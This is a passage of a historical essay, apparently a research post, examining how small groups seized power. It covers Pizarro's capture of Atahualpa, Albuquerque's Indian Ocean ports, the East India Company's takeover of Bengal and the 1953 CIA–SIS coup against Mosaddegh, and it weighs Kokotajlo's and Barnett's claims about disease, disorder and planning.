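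Atahualpa offered to buy his freedom by filling a room 22 feet long and 17 wide with gold, to about one and a half times a man's height, and then twice over with silver. While the treasure came in, the Spaniards let him keep his court and act as ruler, and Atahualpa's men killed Huascar. In July 1533, after he had paid, Pizarro accused him of secretly summoning an army, held a hasty trial and condemned him to burn. Atahualpa accepted baptism, so the Spaniards strangled him instead. Covey finds little evidence for the alleged conspiracy.

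### Whether Pizarro copied Mexico

Many people who compare the two conquests assume that Pizarro copied Cortés. Lakeman writes that Pizarro planned to use the conquest of Mexico as a "playbook", but can only guess how a man who could not read had learned about it. Kokotajlo at first only presumed this, but became more confident after reading Prescott. Before starting the book, he had given a 90% probability, among other forecasts, that Pizarro designed his strategy to learn from Cortés's experience. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he marked this forecast correct on the grounds that Pizarro had "even interviewed" Cortés.

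Prescott's account of Pizarro's stay at court supports a weaker claim. Cortés was there at the same time, seeking a reward for conquering Mexico, so the two men very probably talked. Prescott also repeats a story that Cortés helped Pizarro raise money, but the only source he cites is a book that a member of the Pizarro family published in 1639, more than a century later. Popular histories add a meeting at the port of Palos, but nobody recorded what Cortés told Pizarro there.

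Xeres also reports that Pizarro comforted the captive Atahualpa by claiming to have already conquered greater kingdoms than his, and defeated more powerful lords, with the few Christians who were with him. Pizarro had not done this, and Cortés was the only Spaniard in the Americas who could plausibly have said it. Pizarro may have borrowed Cortés's record to impress Atahualpa, or Xeres may have embellished the speech. Either way, it suggests that the Spaniards had Mexico in mind, though not that they took their plan from it.

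Covey traces the hostage-taking to Iberian knightly custom. Medieval knights had long tried to capture noble opponents for lavish ransoms, and Pizarro's men knew the practice from ballads about heroes such as El Cid, an eleventh-century Castilian warlord. It had also worked twice in recent years. The forces of Charles V, who ruled both Spain and the Holy Roman Empire, captured King Francis I of France at Pavia in 1525, and Pope Clement VII surrendered to Charles's soldiers during the sack of Rome in 1527. Both prisoners made political concessions and large payments for their freedom. Pizarro almost certainly knew about Pavia, because when he was at court, Charles was still enjoying his victory and holding Francis's two young sons hostage in Spain.

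The ransom fits Covey's explanation better than it fits the Mexican precedent, since Cortés used Moctezuma to control a city and never offered to free him for a fixed price. Killing Atahualpa after he had paid fits neither. Pizarro probably also drew on his own experience. Spaniards in the Caribbean and Central America had been luring local chiefs into meetings and seizing them for decades, and Pizarro had been there for most of that time. He almost certainly knew the tactic, but the evidence that he took it from Mexico in particular is only moderate.

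The conquest of Mexico probably also taught the Spaniards a more general lesson, that a few hundred men could bring down an empire of millions. No Spaniard had good reason to believe this before 1521. Afterwards, adventurers went looking for a second Mexico, and the king readily licensed them. Kokotajlo concludes from Prescott that the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs, and thinks that a ruler who knew would not have let the Spaniards past his forts or entered the square unarmed.

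According to Covey, the Spaniards at Cajamarca did not think they had conquered an empire. They had learned on the way that Huascar was the acknowledged ruler and Atahualpa a rebel warlord, and they were eager to meet Huascar before deciding what to do next. Pizarro found it convenient to treat Atahualpa, his prisoner, as the legitimate Inca only after Huascar was murdered, and even then he was building alliances with other claimants. Later writers recast the ambush at Cajamarca as the decisive battle of the conquest.

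The claim that Atahualpa was a usurper calls for some caution, because Pizarro's defenders wanted him to be one so that killing him would not count as regicide. Xeres has Pizarro tell Atahualpa that the Spaniards had come to conquer the land. That was an aim, but Pizarro's actions suggest he had not settled on the later steps. He took Atahualpa hostage, collected a ransom, and looked for a new partner when Atahualpa was no longer useful. This is closer to trying something and adjusting to the result than to copying a template.

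### Client rulers, allies and Manco Inca's war

Pizarro chose another of Huayna Capac's sons, Tupac Huallpa, as the new ruler and set out with him for Cuzco in August 1533. Tupac Huallpa died on the way. Pizarro then allied with Tupac Huallpa's brother Manco Inca, who escorted the Spaniards into the capital in November. Spaniards had ruled through local princes since the Canaries, and the step was familiar to the Incas too. Lakeman notes that the Incas often won over the leaders of states they conquered and kept much of the existing government in place.

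Mikecz (2026), in *Re-Visualizing History*, estimates that more than 10,000 Andeans, Central Americans and Africans travelled with the 300 to 500 Spaniards who marched to Cuzco. Spanish eyewitnesses described the march as the relentless advance of a few hundred men. No witness recorded a total, so Mikecz worked it out from other evidence. The Spaniards were carrying at least 17,000 kilograms of gold and silver, which alone required about a thousand porters. The Wanka, a people of the central Andes, later testified that they had supplied several thousand porters. Inca nobles scouted as far as 700 kilometres ahead. Mikecz considers the march more an escorted trip than an invasion, since only five or six Spaniards died on it, all in one battle.

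These allies had their own reasons for helping the Spaniards. The Cañari, a northern people, had sided with Huascar, and Atahualpa had punished them brutally for it. They sent a delegation to the coast to greet the Spaniards. Huascar's relatives needed help against Atahualpa's generals, who still had armies in the field. An earlier conference paper, *An Ethno-Spatial History of Conquest* (Mikecz, 2016), argues that thousands of Andeans were fighting to overthrow the Incas, and that most of the indigenous dead were killed with Andean weapons.

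In 1536 Manco turned on the Spaniards. His armies besieged about 200 of them in Cuzco, together with thousands of their native allies. The Incas barricaded and flooded the streets and dug holes in them to stop the Spaniards from using their horses. Pizarro sent five expeditions from the coast to relieve the city. The Incas wiped out four and chased the leader of the fifth back to Lima, which they also besieged. But Manco's brother Paullu and one of his generals used their power to protect the Spaniards, and Manco eventually retreated into the rainforest. Independent Inca rulers held out there until 1572.

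Some of these expeditions met disaster on the same roads that Pizarro had taken three years earlier. They too had horses and steel weapons, and the epidemic and civil war had already weakened the Incas. However, many of the communities that had fed and informed Pizarro in 1533 were now hostile, and the Spaniards no longer knew what lay ahead. Mikecz concludes that local help mattered more than terrain in making the first march easy. The comparison is imperfect, because by 1536 the Incas had also learned to fight horsemen. Still, it is strong evidence that neither disease nor technology was enough by itself.

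### The dispute over disease and disorder

Like some other readers, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett thought Kokotajlo had badly underrated disease. He cited an estimate that smallpox killed between 60% and 90% of the Inca population within a few years. He also pointed to Africa, where many states had weapons no better than those of the Aztecs and Incas but people had immunity to Old World diseases. Europeans did not conquer most of the continent until the late nineteenth century. He argued that if 90% of a country dies and the survivors fight a civil war, it is misleading to say that a small group with a slight military advantage can take over a large civilisation.

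Kokotajlo answered that even a 90% loss would not change much. If a small force seems to have beaten an opponent 10,000 times its size, but disease had already destroyed nine-tenths of the opponent's strength, the force still beat one 1,000 times its size, which is remarkable. Barnett replied that power shrinks faster than population, because when nine people in ten die, the chain of command collapses and little of the state is left to conquer.

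The number they were arguing about is probably far too high for 1532. It fits better as an estimate of losses over the rest of the century, after several more epidemics and decades of war and forced labour. For the epidemic that killed Huayna Capac, Lakeman gives a death toll of about 200,000 in an empire of eight to ten million, or 2% to 2.5%. That figure is also shaky, since it goes back to secondhand reports. But the empire's chain of command survived the epidemic, since it could still field two large armies for several years afterwards.

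Researchers disagree about what the disease was. *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples* (1993) treats the arrival of smallpox in the Andes before Pizarro as well documented. McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez (2013), in *Why Blame Smallpox?*, question whether smallpox killed Huayna Capac. A report from the Inter-American Institute revisits an 1894 diagnosis that he died of bartonellosis, an infection that still occurs in the Andes. If that diagnosis is right, Pizarro benefited from an epidemic that Europeans did not cause.

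The epidemic mattered most because it killed the ruler and his heir almost together, which helped start the civil war. But the war might have broken out even without an epidemic. Lakeman, following the same popular history, explains that the Incas expected a ruler's sons to fight for the throne. The timing was very lucky for Pizarro, because the war gave him allies and brought Atahualpa to Cajamarca while his best generals were far to the south.

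Prescott's histories of Mexico and Peru, Charles Mann's *1493* and a history of the Portuguese led Kokotajlo to withdraw his caveat about times of chaos. He learned from Prescott that Cortés had controlled Moctezuma for months before smallpox reached Mexico, and that the disease killed Tlaxcalans as well as Mexica. He came to believe that without smallpox Cortés would definitely have had more than a 10% chance of success, and possibly more than 50%. One critic replied that Prescott was a poor guide, because historians of his time wrote unreflectively and lacked many documents that are now available.

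Kokotajlo seems mostly right about disease, but the caveat was about chaos in general, and the case for dropping it is much weaker. Cortés relied on the enemies of the Mexica, Pizarro relied on a civil war, and the Spaniards did badly in Peru when fewer Andeans would help them. Kokotajlo's best reply is that civil wars and resentful subjects are common, so an ambitious group will often find some. That is true, but the caveat is still needed even if its condition is often met. Pizarro's reliance on a civil war also makes his success weaker evidence of good planning than it looks.

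### Albuquerque's ports

Kokotajlo's other example in reply to Barnett was Afonso de Albuquerque, who had no epidemic to help him. His Indian Ocean campaigns also consisted largely of familiar steps. The Portuguese had been capturing and fortifying Moroccan ports since they took Ceuta in 1415, and Albuquerque had fought in Morocco for years. On his first voyage to India, in 1503, he helped the ruler of Cochin against a stronger neighbour and built a fort in the city.

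In 1507 Albuquerque attacked Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, with about 500 men. The king was a boy, and his ministers agreed to pay tribute and let the Portuguese start building a fort. Then several of Albuquerque's captains deserted, preferring to hunt merchant ships, and he had to leave. Early in 1510 he took Goa, on the west coast of India, at the suggestion of a Hindu privateer called Timoji. The ruler of Bijapur, who had held Goa, soon sent an army that drove him out. Albuquerque returned in November, stormed the city and had its Muslim inhabitants massacred.

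The following year Albuquerque captured Malacca, which controlled the main sea route between India and China. He had about 1,200 men and some help from foreign merchants who were on bad terms with the sultan. Kokotajlo stresses that Malacca was a state in its own right, with far more soldiers than Albuquerque had.

In 1513 Albuquerque attacked Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, but the ladders broke under his men's weight as they tried to climb the walls, and he gave up the same day. Kokotajlo is therefore wrong to count the plan as complete by 1513. Albuquerque did not secure Hormuz until 1515, when he returned with a much larger fleet, had the minister who dominated the king killed at a meeting, and kept the king as a client. The Portuguese never managed to close the Red Sea, and by mid-century large quantities of spices were again reaching the Mediterranean through it.

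These campaigns are good evidence that a small force can win repeatedly without an epidemic, but much weaker evidence that it could conquer an empire. Barnett objected that Albuquerque had mostly taken trading ports, and a critic in the discussion of *Predictions questions about conquistadors* described the Portuguese as very minor players in India. The Portuguese also had advantages that Pizarro lacked. Few fleets in the region could beat them at sea, so they could usually sail away from a failed assault, and new ships arrived from Lisbon every year.

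The Spaniards took two empires where epidemics struck, while the Portuguese under Albuquerque took a string of harbours where none did. Disease may explain the difference, but Albuquerque also faced better-armed opponents and wanted only harbours, and three conquests are too few to tell which of these mattered.

Albuquerque's record is more informative about disorder. He found a child on the throne at Hormuz, a discontented Hindu population at Goa and merchants at odds with their sultan in Malacca, though he faced no civil war on the scale of Peru's. At Aden he had no comparable help from inside the city.

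## The East India Company in Bengal, 1756–1765

Unlike Albuquerque, who had captured ports for his king, the English East India Company worked for its shareholders. It reached India a century after him and, for most of its first 150 years, kept mainly to the coast, as he had. Between 1757 and 1765, it gained control of Bengal, one of the richest provinces of the Mughal empire. Nearly every step had a recent precedent, but probably no one had the whole chain in mind.

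### A trading company with powers of war

A chartered company was a business that held special privileges from a ruler, usually including a monopoly. The East India Company's charter of 1600 gave it a monopoly on English trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope. By the eighteenth century its shareholders elected 24 directors, who ran it from London. Phillips and Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire*, call such firms company-states because their charters also gave them a sovereign's powers to wage war, make peace and rule. The historian Philip Stern, in *The Company-State* (2011), argues that the East India Company had behaved like a government in towns such as Madras and Bombay since the seventeenth century.

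In Bengal the Company held Calcutta, which had a small fort, and several trading posts further inland, known as factories. It was subject to the nawab, who governed the province in the name of the Mughal emperor in Delhi but in practice ruled independently. The emperor had exempted the Company from customs duties in 1717, and its employees claimed the same exemption for their private trade. Marshall (1996), in *The Origins of British Empire in India*, explains that their claim cost the nawab money, and that Calcutta was becoming a rich foreign enclave beyond his control. Europeans put the town's population at more than 100,000, though they probably exaggerated.

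Until 1756 the nawabs could force the Company to pay. Richard Becher, a Company official, gave two examples in evidence for the House of Commons' *Report from the Select Committee* (1773). In about 1744 the nawab Alivardi Khan demanded money for his army, and the Company gave him 350,000 rupees, or roughly £35,000. A few years later he stopped the Company's trade and surrounded its factories for months, until it compensated an Armenian merchant whose goods the British navy had seized.

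### What Dupleix had done in the south

The Company's method in Bengal came from south-eastern India, where the French had used it first. In 1749 rival claimants were fighting over two thrones there, that of the nawab of Arcot, who ruled the coastal region called the Carnatic, and that of the Nizam of Hyderabad, further inland. Joseph-François Dupleix, who governed the French company's settlements, backed a claimant to each. According to Marshall, the French raised troops under their own officers, first for the nawab and then for the Nizam, and received very large grants of revenue in return. The Marquis de Bussy then stayed in Hyderabad for years, commanding the force that the Nizam maintained.

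The English responded by lending troops to a rival nawab of Arcot, and they too took payment in revenue. Robert Clive, who had come to Madras as a clerk, made his name as a soldier in this war. He therefore knew firsthand how a trading company could back one side in a disputed succession, put its candidate on the throne and fund itself from his taxes.

People in Bengal may also have drawn a lesson from southern India. *The Making of British India* (Muir, 1915) reprints a letter by John Zephaniah Holwell, a member of the Calcutta council, about the advice Alivardi gave his grandson shortly before dying. Alivardi supposedly warned that the Europeans had used quarrels between southern rulers to divide up the country, and told his grandson to allow the English neither forts nor soldiers. Holwell heard this second hand, and he had an interest in making the later attack on Calcutta look long planned.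 But he wrote the letter in November 1756, seven months before the Company overthrew the nawab, so someone had already seen the danger by then.

### The loss and recovery of Calcutta

The grandson, Siraj-ud-daula, became nawab in April 1756. He was soon angry with the English for sheltering Krishnadas, a wealthy official's son, and for their fortifications. Witnesses gave the House of Commons different accounts of why he attacked them. Charles Manningham, who had sat on the Calcutta council, thought nobody could explain the attack. Becher believed the nawab wanted money and used the protection of Krishnadas as a pretext.

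In June 1756 Siraj-ud-daula seized the Company's trading post at Kasimbazar, near his capital, Murshidabad, and marched on Calcutta with a very large army. The governor, Roger Drake, fled to the ships, and the fort fell on 20 June. Holwell said the garrison had fewer than 250 fighting men, but the French, watching from their settlement nearby, put it at 600 Europeans and blamed the defeat on panic. That night many prisoners suffocated in a small cell known as the Black Hole. Holwell, who survived, put the dead at about 150, but later historians have suggested much lower figures.

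Clive and Admiral Charles Watson brought an expedition from Madras, where the British had built up their forces to fight the French, and retook Calcutta in January 1757. On 9 February the nawab signed a treaty that confirmed the Company's privileges, promised to restore its property and let it fortify the city. These terms left the Company better off on paper than it had been before the attack. If it had wanted only to trade safely and had trusted the nawab, it could have stopped there.

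The Company did not trust Siraj-ud-daula. Britain and France were at war again, and in March Clive captured the French settlement at Chandernagore. Siraj-ud-daula took the French fugitives into his pay, and the English heard that he was inviting Bussy to march north from Hyderabad. The English, who would soon overthrow him, feared that he would use French troops to drive them out.

### Mir Jafar, the bankers and the false treaty

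At the end of April William Watts, the Company's agent at Kasimbazar, passed on an offer from Mir Jafar, the paymaster of the nawab's army. Mir Jafar said most of the leading officers were ready to desert Siraj-ud-daula if the Company would support them. Clive showed the letters to the committee in charge at Calcutta on 1 May. According to its later report to London, which Muir reprints, the committee expected the nawab to break the treaty once he felt strong enough. It also thought someone would probably overthrow him anyway, and that the Company would gain little from this unless it joined in and set its own terms.

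The committee had just broken a peace treaty and needed to justify itself, so it had good reason to stress that the idea came from the nawab's own court. Marshall thinks the British may have been encouraging opposition to Siraj-ud-daula even before he took Calcutta. Marshall also reports that some historians, notably Sushil Chaudhury, believe the British engineered the crisis and that Indians played a smaller part in it than most accounts suggest. Still, the plot depended on powerful people in Murshidabad, including the Jagat Seths, a banking family that managed the nawabs' finances. Siraj-ud-daula had mistreated them, and they had the money and the contacts in Delhi to make a new ruler acceptable.

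The conspirators had about seven weeks. The Company put its troops into quarters to avoid suspicion. Clive sent an envoy, Luke Scrafton, to the nawab with a letter, but Scrafton's real task was to try to speak to Mir Jafar.

Meanwhile Omichund, a rich merchant who had acted as a go-between, demanded a large share of the nawab's treasure for keeping quiet. Clive had two treaties drawn up, a genuine one that gave Omichund nothing and a false one to show him that promised him his money. Watson refused to sign the false treaty, so someone else wrote his name on it. According to an article in *Indian Antiquary Vol 47*, Mir Jafar's agent received copies of both on 3 June for his master to inspect. Two days later Watts had himself carried into Mir Jafar's palace in a covered litter, and Mir Jafar signed the genuine one. By then Omichund may have suspected something. Watts escaped from the capital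 on the evening of 12 June, and the army set out the next day. The report to London left out Omichund and the trick.

The committee could have thought of forging a document without a precedent, but the amount of planning in these weeks stands out. The committee negotiated the terms, hid its preparations and timed the march so that the nawab could not gather all his troops. However, it was planning only a short time ahead, and its partners could tell it what was happening at court.

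### Plassey

The armies met on 23 June 1757 near the village of Plassey, south of Murshidabad. Clive reported that he had about 1,000 Europeans, 2,000 sepoys (Indian soldiers in European service) and eight cannon. He estimated the nawab's army at 15,000 cavalry and 35,000 infantry, with more than forty cannon.

UCLA's *Battle of Plassey* describes the result as decided long before the soldiers arrived, but Clive's own dispatch suggests that he was much less sure. He kept his men behind the mud banks of a mango grove all morning, hoping to attack the enemy camp after dark. A large body of troops on his right gave no signal, so his men repeatedly fired at them to keep them away. The troops turned out to be Mir Jafar's. The nawab's gunners withdrew around noon, the British seized some high ground near the camp, and when several enemy officers fell, Clive ordered an assault. He lost 22 dead and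 50 wounded, and thought he had killed about 500. The plot explains why so much of the nawab's army did nothing, but Clive still had to defeat the rest without knowing whether his ally Mir Jafar would keep his word.

Siraj-ud-daula fled but was captured, and Mir Jafar's son had him killed. At the palace, Mir Jafar refused to take the throne until Clive led him to it. Pizarro had ruled through Manco Inca in a similar way, but Clive had a more recent example in Arcot, where he had helped to do the same.

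The new nawab, Mir Jafar, began his reign heavily in debt. The treaty obliged him to pay 17.7 million rupees in compensation, or about £1.8 million, but the treasury held only about 15 million rupees. The head of the Jagat Seth house arranged for him to pay half at once and the rest over three years. There were also private gifts, of which a parliamentary committee later traced about £1.25 million, including £234,000 to Clive. A week after the battle, Clive assured Mir Jafar that the English would not interfere in his government and would return to Calcutta and their trade when he no longer needed their army. But Mir Jafar could not pay both the Company and his own soldiers, so he continued to need the English army.

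### How revenue paid for troops that secured more revenue

The treaty of 1757 gave the Company the land revenue of a district south of Calcutta, subject to a yearly payment. Clive guessed that the district would bring in a million rupees a year, or £100,000. The committee at Calcutta asked London for a garrison of 2,000 Europeans and promised that the new acquisitions would more than cover the expense. Clive wrote in 1759 that the Company could have as many Indian soldiers as it liked, because it paid and treated them much better than Indian rulers did.

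By 1760 Mir Jafar was far behind on his payments for the Company's troops. A new governor, Henry Vansittart, made him hand over power to his son-in-law, Mir Kasim, who assigned the Company the revenues of three more districts, Burdwan, Midnapur and Chittagong, to pay for its army. Muir calls this the first instance of a method that the British later used widely. However, both the French and the English had taken revenue in exchange for troops in the south a decade earlier. Members of the Calcutta council again received large presents when the nawab changed.

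Mir Kasim was a far more capable ruler. He paid off the debt to the Company, cut the cost of his court and began training a better army. The private trade of the Company's employees led to the next war. They traded all over Bengal without paying duty, while Indian merchants had to pay. When Mir Kasim could not make the English pay, he abolished the duties for everyone. Every council member except Vansittart and Warren Hastings, the future governor-general, insisted that he restore them for Indians. In 1763 William Ellis, the Company's chief at Patna, attacked the city, and open war followed. Mir Kasim killed many of his British prisoners and fled west to Awadh, and the Company put the elderly Mir Jafar back on the throne.

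In October 1764 Mir Kasim's allies, the ruler of Awadh and the emperor Shah Alam II, met the Company's army at Buxar with about 40,000 men. Unlike at Plassey, no conspirators had agreed to stand aside, and the Company lost more than 280 dead. Marshall gives the Company's strength as 5,300 sepoys, 850 Europeans and 20 field guns, compared with about 2,000 sepoys and 900 Europeans at Plassey seven years earlier. The Company had grown stronger mainly by hiring Indians, whom it increasingly paid with Indian taxes.

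Victory at Buxar gave the Company access to revenue of about £3 million a year, roughly thirty times what Clive had expected from the district he gained after Plassey. The Company could now afford a much larger army, which protected its trade and enforced tax collection. It also stopped shipping silver to Bengal and bought its export goods with the province's own revenue.

This only worked while the Company kept winning. Marshall credits its victories over much larger armies to well-drilled infantry, field artillery and good supply. Indian rulers soon adopted the same methods, and within a few years the southern state of Mysore was pressing the British hard. Bengal also differed from Peru, where Pizarro found an empire that had just been through a civil war. Older historians thought the Company filled a vacuum after the Mughal empire collapsed. Many now argue that it profited from Bengal's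 strength, because the nawabs had built an efficient tax system and close ties with bankers, and the Company could take over both. Other historians reject this and see an armed seizure that quickly damaged a prosperous economy. On either view, Bengal already had people who knew how to collect its taxes when the Company took over.

### The diwani

The Company took over these taxes by accepting an existing Mughal office, the diwani, or office of diwan. A Mughal province traditionally had a governor in charge of soldiers and police, and a separate diwan who collected the revenue and oversaw civil justice. The court in Delhi, which had received little money from Bengal for years, had already approached Clive about the diwani by January 1759. He declined because the Company had too few troops to back up such a position and he did not want to alarm Mir Jafar.

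Clive went home in 1760 and returned as governor in 1765. By then Mir Jafar had died, a boy was nawab, and the defeated emperor, Shah Alam, needed protection and money. On 12 August he granted the Company the diwani of Bengal and the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa for ever. The Company had to send him about £260,000 a year and give the nawab about £530,000 for his household and administration. If the revenue really came to £3 million, this left some £2.2 million. The emperor stated in his decree that the Company could keep the remainder because it had to maintain a large army.

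The step had thus been familiar to Indians for generations, and the Company kept the outward form of the old government, leaving the nawab on his throne and Indian officials collecting the taxes. But the new diwan was a foreign company, and neither the nawab nor the emperor had the power to dismiss it. No trading company had ever governed anything on the scale of these provinces, which had about 20 million people. The closest parallel was in Java, where the Dutch company had made the local princes its tributaries.

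In Britain it was unclear whether the Company or the state had the right to Bengal's revenues. *The British Enlightenment and Ideas of Empire in India 1756-1773*, a 2005 dissertation, describes how the government tried and failed to assert its own right to them in 1767, though the Company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year.

The Company had plenty of examples of how to gain influence over an Indian ruler, but its employees had little idea how to govern a province. They could oppress people and had no duty to protect them. According to Muir, demands for more revenue fell on the peasants, while the employees' private trade became more abusive than ever. A famine in 1770 killed a third of the population, by contemporary estimates, and some employees made large profits from the shortage. The Company was close to bankruptcy and asked the government to excuse it from its payment. It did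 not decide to run the revenue system directly until 1772.

### Whether anyone planned it

The directors in London clearly did not want territory. Parker (1977), in *The Directors of the East India Company, 1754-1790*, says that until the 1750s they steadfastly resisted any move by their employees towards taking it. That is too sweeping, because the Company went to war with the Mughals in 1686 and lost, but it fits the decades before Plassey well. The directors expected wars and administration to cost more than they brought in. The French company felt the same. Aspects of History's *‘No more victories! No more conquests!’* takes its title from an order that the French royal commissioner sent to Dupleix in 1752, and quotes a former English director, Alexander Hume, who wanted no conquests from the French either.

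London had limited control over events in Bengal because a letter took around half a year to arrive. The committee at Calcutta agreed in May 1757 to overthrow Siraj-ud-daula and reported it in July. Marshall judges that the conquests were neither planned nor directed from Britain, whose official policy opposed them. Yet London never reversed them and kept sending soldiers. The Company's directors had warned the government in 1756 that losing the Indian settlements would damage public credit, since customs duties on Asian goods were worth four times the dividend. Once Bengal's revenue supported the trade, giving up the province would have been dangerous too. The British state's ships and troops had helped from the beginning, although William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019) stresses that a private company, rather than the state, conquered Bengal.

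Muir goes much further and claims that "Never was Empire less the result of design". The letters he reprints are evidence against this. In January 1759 Clive wrote to William Pitt, the minister running the war, that the Company might soon be able to take sovereignty over Bengal. He thought 2,000 Europeans would be enough, that Indian recruits would fill the ranks, and that the emperor would agree in return for regular payments. He expected an income of £2 million a year. Clive doubted that a trading company could hold so much territory, and suggested the government take it over. Pitt replied evasively.

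This was impressive foresight, and Clive could not have invented it afterwards, because he wrote it down six years before the diwani. But he predicted the result much better than the steps that led to it. He was away from India when Vansittart replaced Mir Jafar, when the council quarrelled with Mir Kasim over customs duties and when the army fought at Buxar. The men who took these steps wanted to cover the army's pay, protect their private trade or win a war that one of them had provoked. *Forging the Conqueror's Sword* (Welsch, 2010) notes that historians have long credited the empire to employees in India but have seldom asked why these men became ambitious for territory. In Bengal, the employees' own fortunes must be a large part of the answer.

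Clive did not stick to his scheme either. In 1757 he had told Mir Jafar that the English wanted only trade, and in 1759 he proposed taking the whole province. Before returning to govern Bengal, he advised the directors not to go beyond the three districts Mir Kasim had ceded. He warned that if they made conquest their rule, they would be led "from acquisition to acquisition" until the whole empire was in arms against them. According to Marshall, Clive seriously planned to take everything for the Company only on his return in 1765, when he knew the nawab's government was finished.

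## The 1953 coup in Iran

In the spring of 1953 American and British intelligence officers wrote a plan for removing Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. It set out the whole chain of steps in advance, which nobody had done in Bengal. Their attempt failed on the night of 15 August, but Mosaddegh fell anyway four days later. Historians can compare the plan with what happened, so the case is a good test of how much of a seizure of power people can work out beforehand.

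Mosaddegh took office in April 1951 and immediately nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which was half-owned by the British government. Britain imposed an embargo and looked for ways to replace him. It got the American help it wanted only after Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953. Eisenhower's officials feared that the Tudeh, Iran's Communist party, would profit from the country's disorder. Mosaddegh had also quarrelled with the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, over control of the army.

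The fullest source is *Overthrow of Premier Mossadeq of Iran* (Wilber, 1969), a secret history by one of the coup's planners at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Donald Wilber wrote it in March 1954, and a former official leaked it to the *New York Times* in 2000. In a commentary published with the history (Byrne, 2000), the political scientist Mark Gasiorowski notes that Wilber was not in Iran during the coup and must have relied on what the participants told him. But Wilber attached planning documents written before the coup.

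Official records have come out slowly. The State Department's 1989 collection omitted the American and British intelligence services, according to the National Security Archive's *Iran 1953 State Department Finally Releases Updated Official History* (2017). The department published a supplement in 2017. Its second edition, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, Iran, 1951–1954* (Van Hook, 2018), devotes 140 documents to March to August 1953. Some gaps are probably permanent. *Zendebad, Shah!* (Koch, 1998), a later internal CIA history, reports that agency staff destroyed most of the operational files in 1962 because they needed the space.

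### The written plan

In a study of 16 April 1953, CIA staff concluded that the Shah and General Fazlollah Zahedi, a former member of Mosaddegh's cabinet, had a good chance of overthrowing Mosaddegh with the agency's money and agents. They would especially need to get the largest crowds into the streets and have a sizeable part of the Tehran garrison refuse Mosaddegh's orders. Wilber and Norman Darbyshire, the head of the Iran branch of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), spent the second half of May in Cyprus turning this idea into a plan. Other CIA officers revised it in Beirut, SIS hardly changed it, and by 11 July both Winston Churchill and Eisenhower had approved it.

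The planners wanted the change of government to look legal. They meant to have the Shah sign royal decrees (*firmans*) in favour of Zahedi, and expected the parliament, or Majlis, to start the process of replacing Mosaddegh. The CIA's Tehran station had a million dollars to spend. It also had permission to spend a million rials a week, about $11,000, on buying the cooperation of Majlis members. CIA artists drew cartoons of Mosaddegh, and the station lent one newspaper owner about $45,000. By early August some twenty newspapers were printing violent attacks on Mosaddegh.

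The planners relied mainly on Iranian agents to influence crowds and clergy. SIS contributed the three Rashidian brothers, who had contacts in the army, the press, the mosques and the street gangs. Two other men, whom Wilber calls Djalili and Keyvani, worked for the CIA. To make religious leaders fear a Communist takeover, the CIA's agents threatened them in the Tudeh's name and staged a sham bombing at one leader's house.

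The military part of the plan was the weakest. The planners had hoped that Zahedi would bring troops, but he had no support in any of Tehran's five brigades. SIS vouched for one brigade commander, who turned out to be unreliable, and American military intelligence didn't have a map of the forces in the city. George Carroll, the CIA's military planner, didn't meet Colonel Zand-Karimi, who had friends among the officers commanding smaller units, until the first days of August. They drew up a scheme involving about forty of these officers. They also agreed that if Zand-Karimi and his closest friends were arrested, the others would take it as a signal to act independently.

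The Shah was just as difficult. His twin sister pleaded with him, as did General Norman Schwarzkopf, an American who had once headed a military mission in Iran. The Shah feared hidden microphones, so he and Schwarzkopf sat on a table in the middle of a ballroom. One of the Rashidians proved that he spoke for Britain by having the BBC broadcast a phrase he and the Shah had agreed on. Kermit Roosevelt, the CIA officer in charge of the operation, threatened to leave the country.

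Meanwhile, Mosaddegh dissolved the Majlis through a plainly rigged referendum, with about two million votes in favour and a few hundred against. Wilber thinks Mosaddegh did this partly because opposition deputies, with the CIA's encouragement, were refusing to resign. The planners had lost the parliament they expected to use, but the Shah believed that without a parliament he could dismiss the prime minister himself. By 13 August he had signed two decrees, one dismissing Mosaddegh and one appointing Zahedi.

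### The night of 15–16 August

An officer in the plot revealed it, and Mosaddegh's chief of staff, General Taghi Riahi, later said he knew all the details by 5 p.m. on 15 August. A Tudeh newspaper had been predicting a coup for two days. Shortly before midnight, pro-Shah soldiers cut some telephone lines and arrested the foreign minister, Hossein Fatemi. Colonel Nematollah Nasiri, commander of the Imperial Guard, set out to deliver the decree to Mosaddegh, but troops loyal to Mosaddegh arrested him.

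General Batmanghelich, who was supposed to take over army headquarters, saw tanks there and turned back. He urged Zahedi to flee, but Zahedi laughed at him. By about 2:30, even the officers still willing to go on thought they had lost. At 5:45 the government announced on Radio Tehran that it had stopped a coup. The Shah flew to Baghdad and then to Rome.

Wilber blames the leak mainly on the long delay. He also thinks the attempt might still have succeeded if most of the participants had not been inept or indecisive.

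### How Mosaddegh fell

Roosevelt thought he still had a slight chance. Until then, the decrees had been used to make a military takeover look legal. Now he wanted as many people as possible to see them, so that soldiers would have to choose between the Shah and Mosaddegh. The station sent the news to the Associated Press, arranged for American reporters to see Zahedi's decree, and passed photographs of it around the army. Djalili and Keyvani, who were out of touch with the station, invented an interview with Zahedi and got it printed.

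On the evening of 17 August the leaders of the plot met for about four hours in the American embassy compound. They chose the 19th for a large demonstration and planned to send a cleric to Qom to ask the senior ayatollah, Borujerdi, for a decree calling for holy war against Communism. Messengers also went to garrisons in Isfahan and Kermanshah to ask for troops. None of this outside help decided the outcome: Wilber does not record that Borujerdi issued the decree, and the division from Kermanshah reached Tehran after the fighting ended.

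Mosaddegh's supporters unintentionally did a lot to help the Shah. Fatemi called him a traitor whom the people wanted to send to the gallows. Tudeh members pulled down statues of his father and demanded a republic. Djalili and Keyvani made this look worse by sending out gangs to pose as Communists and loot shops. On the evening of the 18th the government told its security forces to clear the streets, and some policemen beat up Tudeh members while shouting support for the Shah. That evening CIA headquarters sent word that it was ready to stop, quoting the State Department's view that the operation "has been tried and failed".

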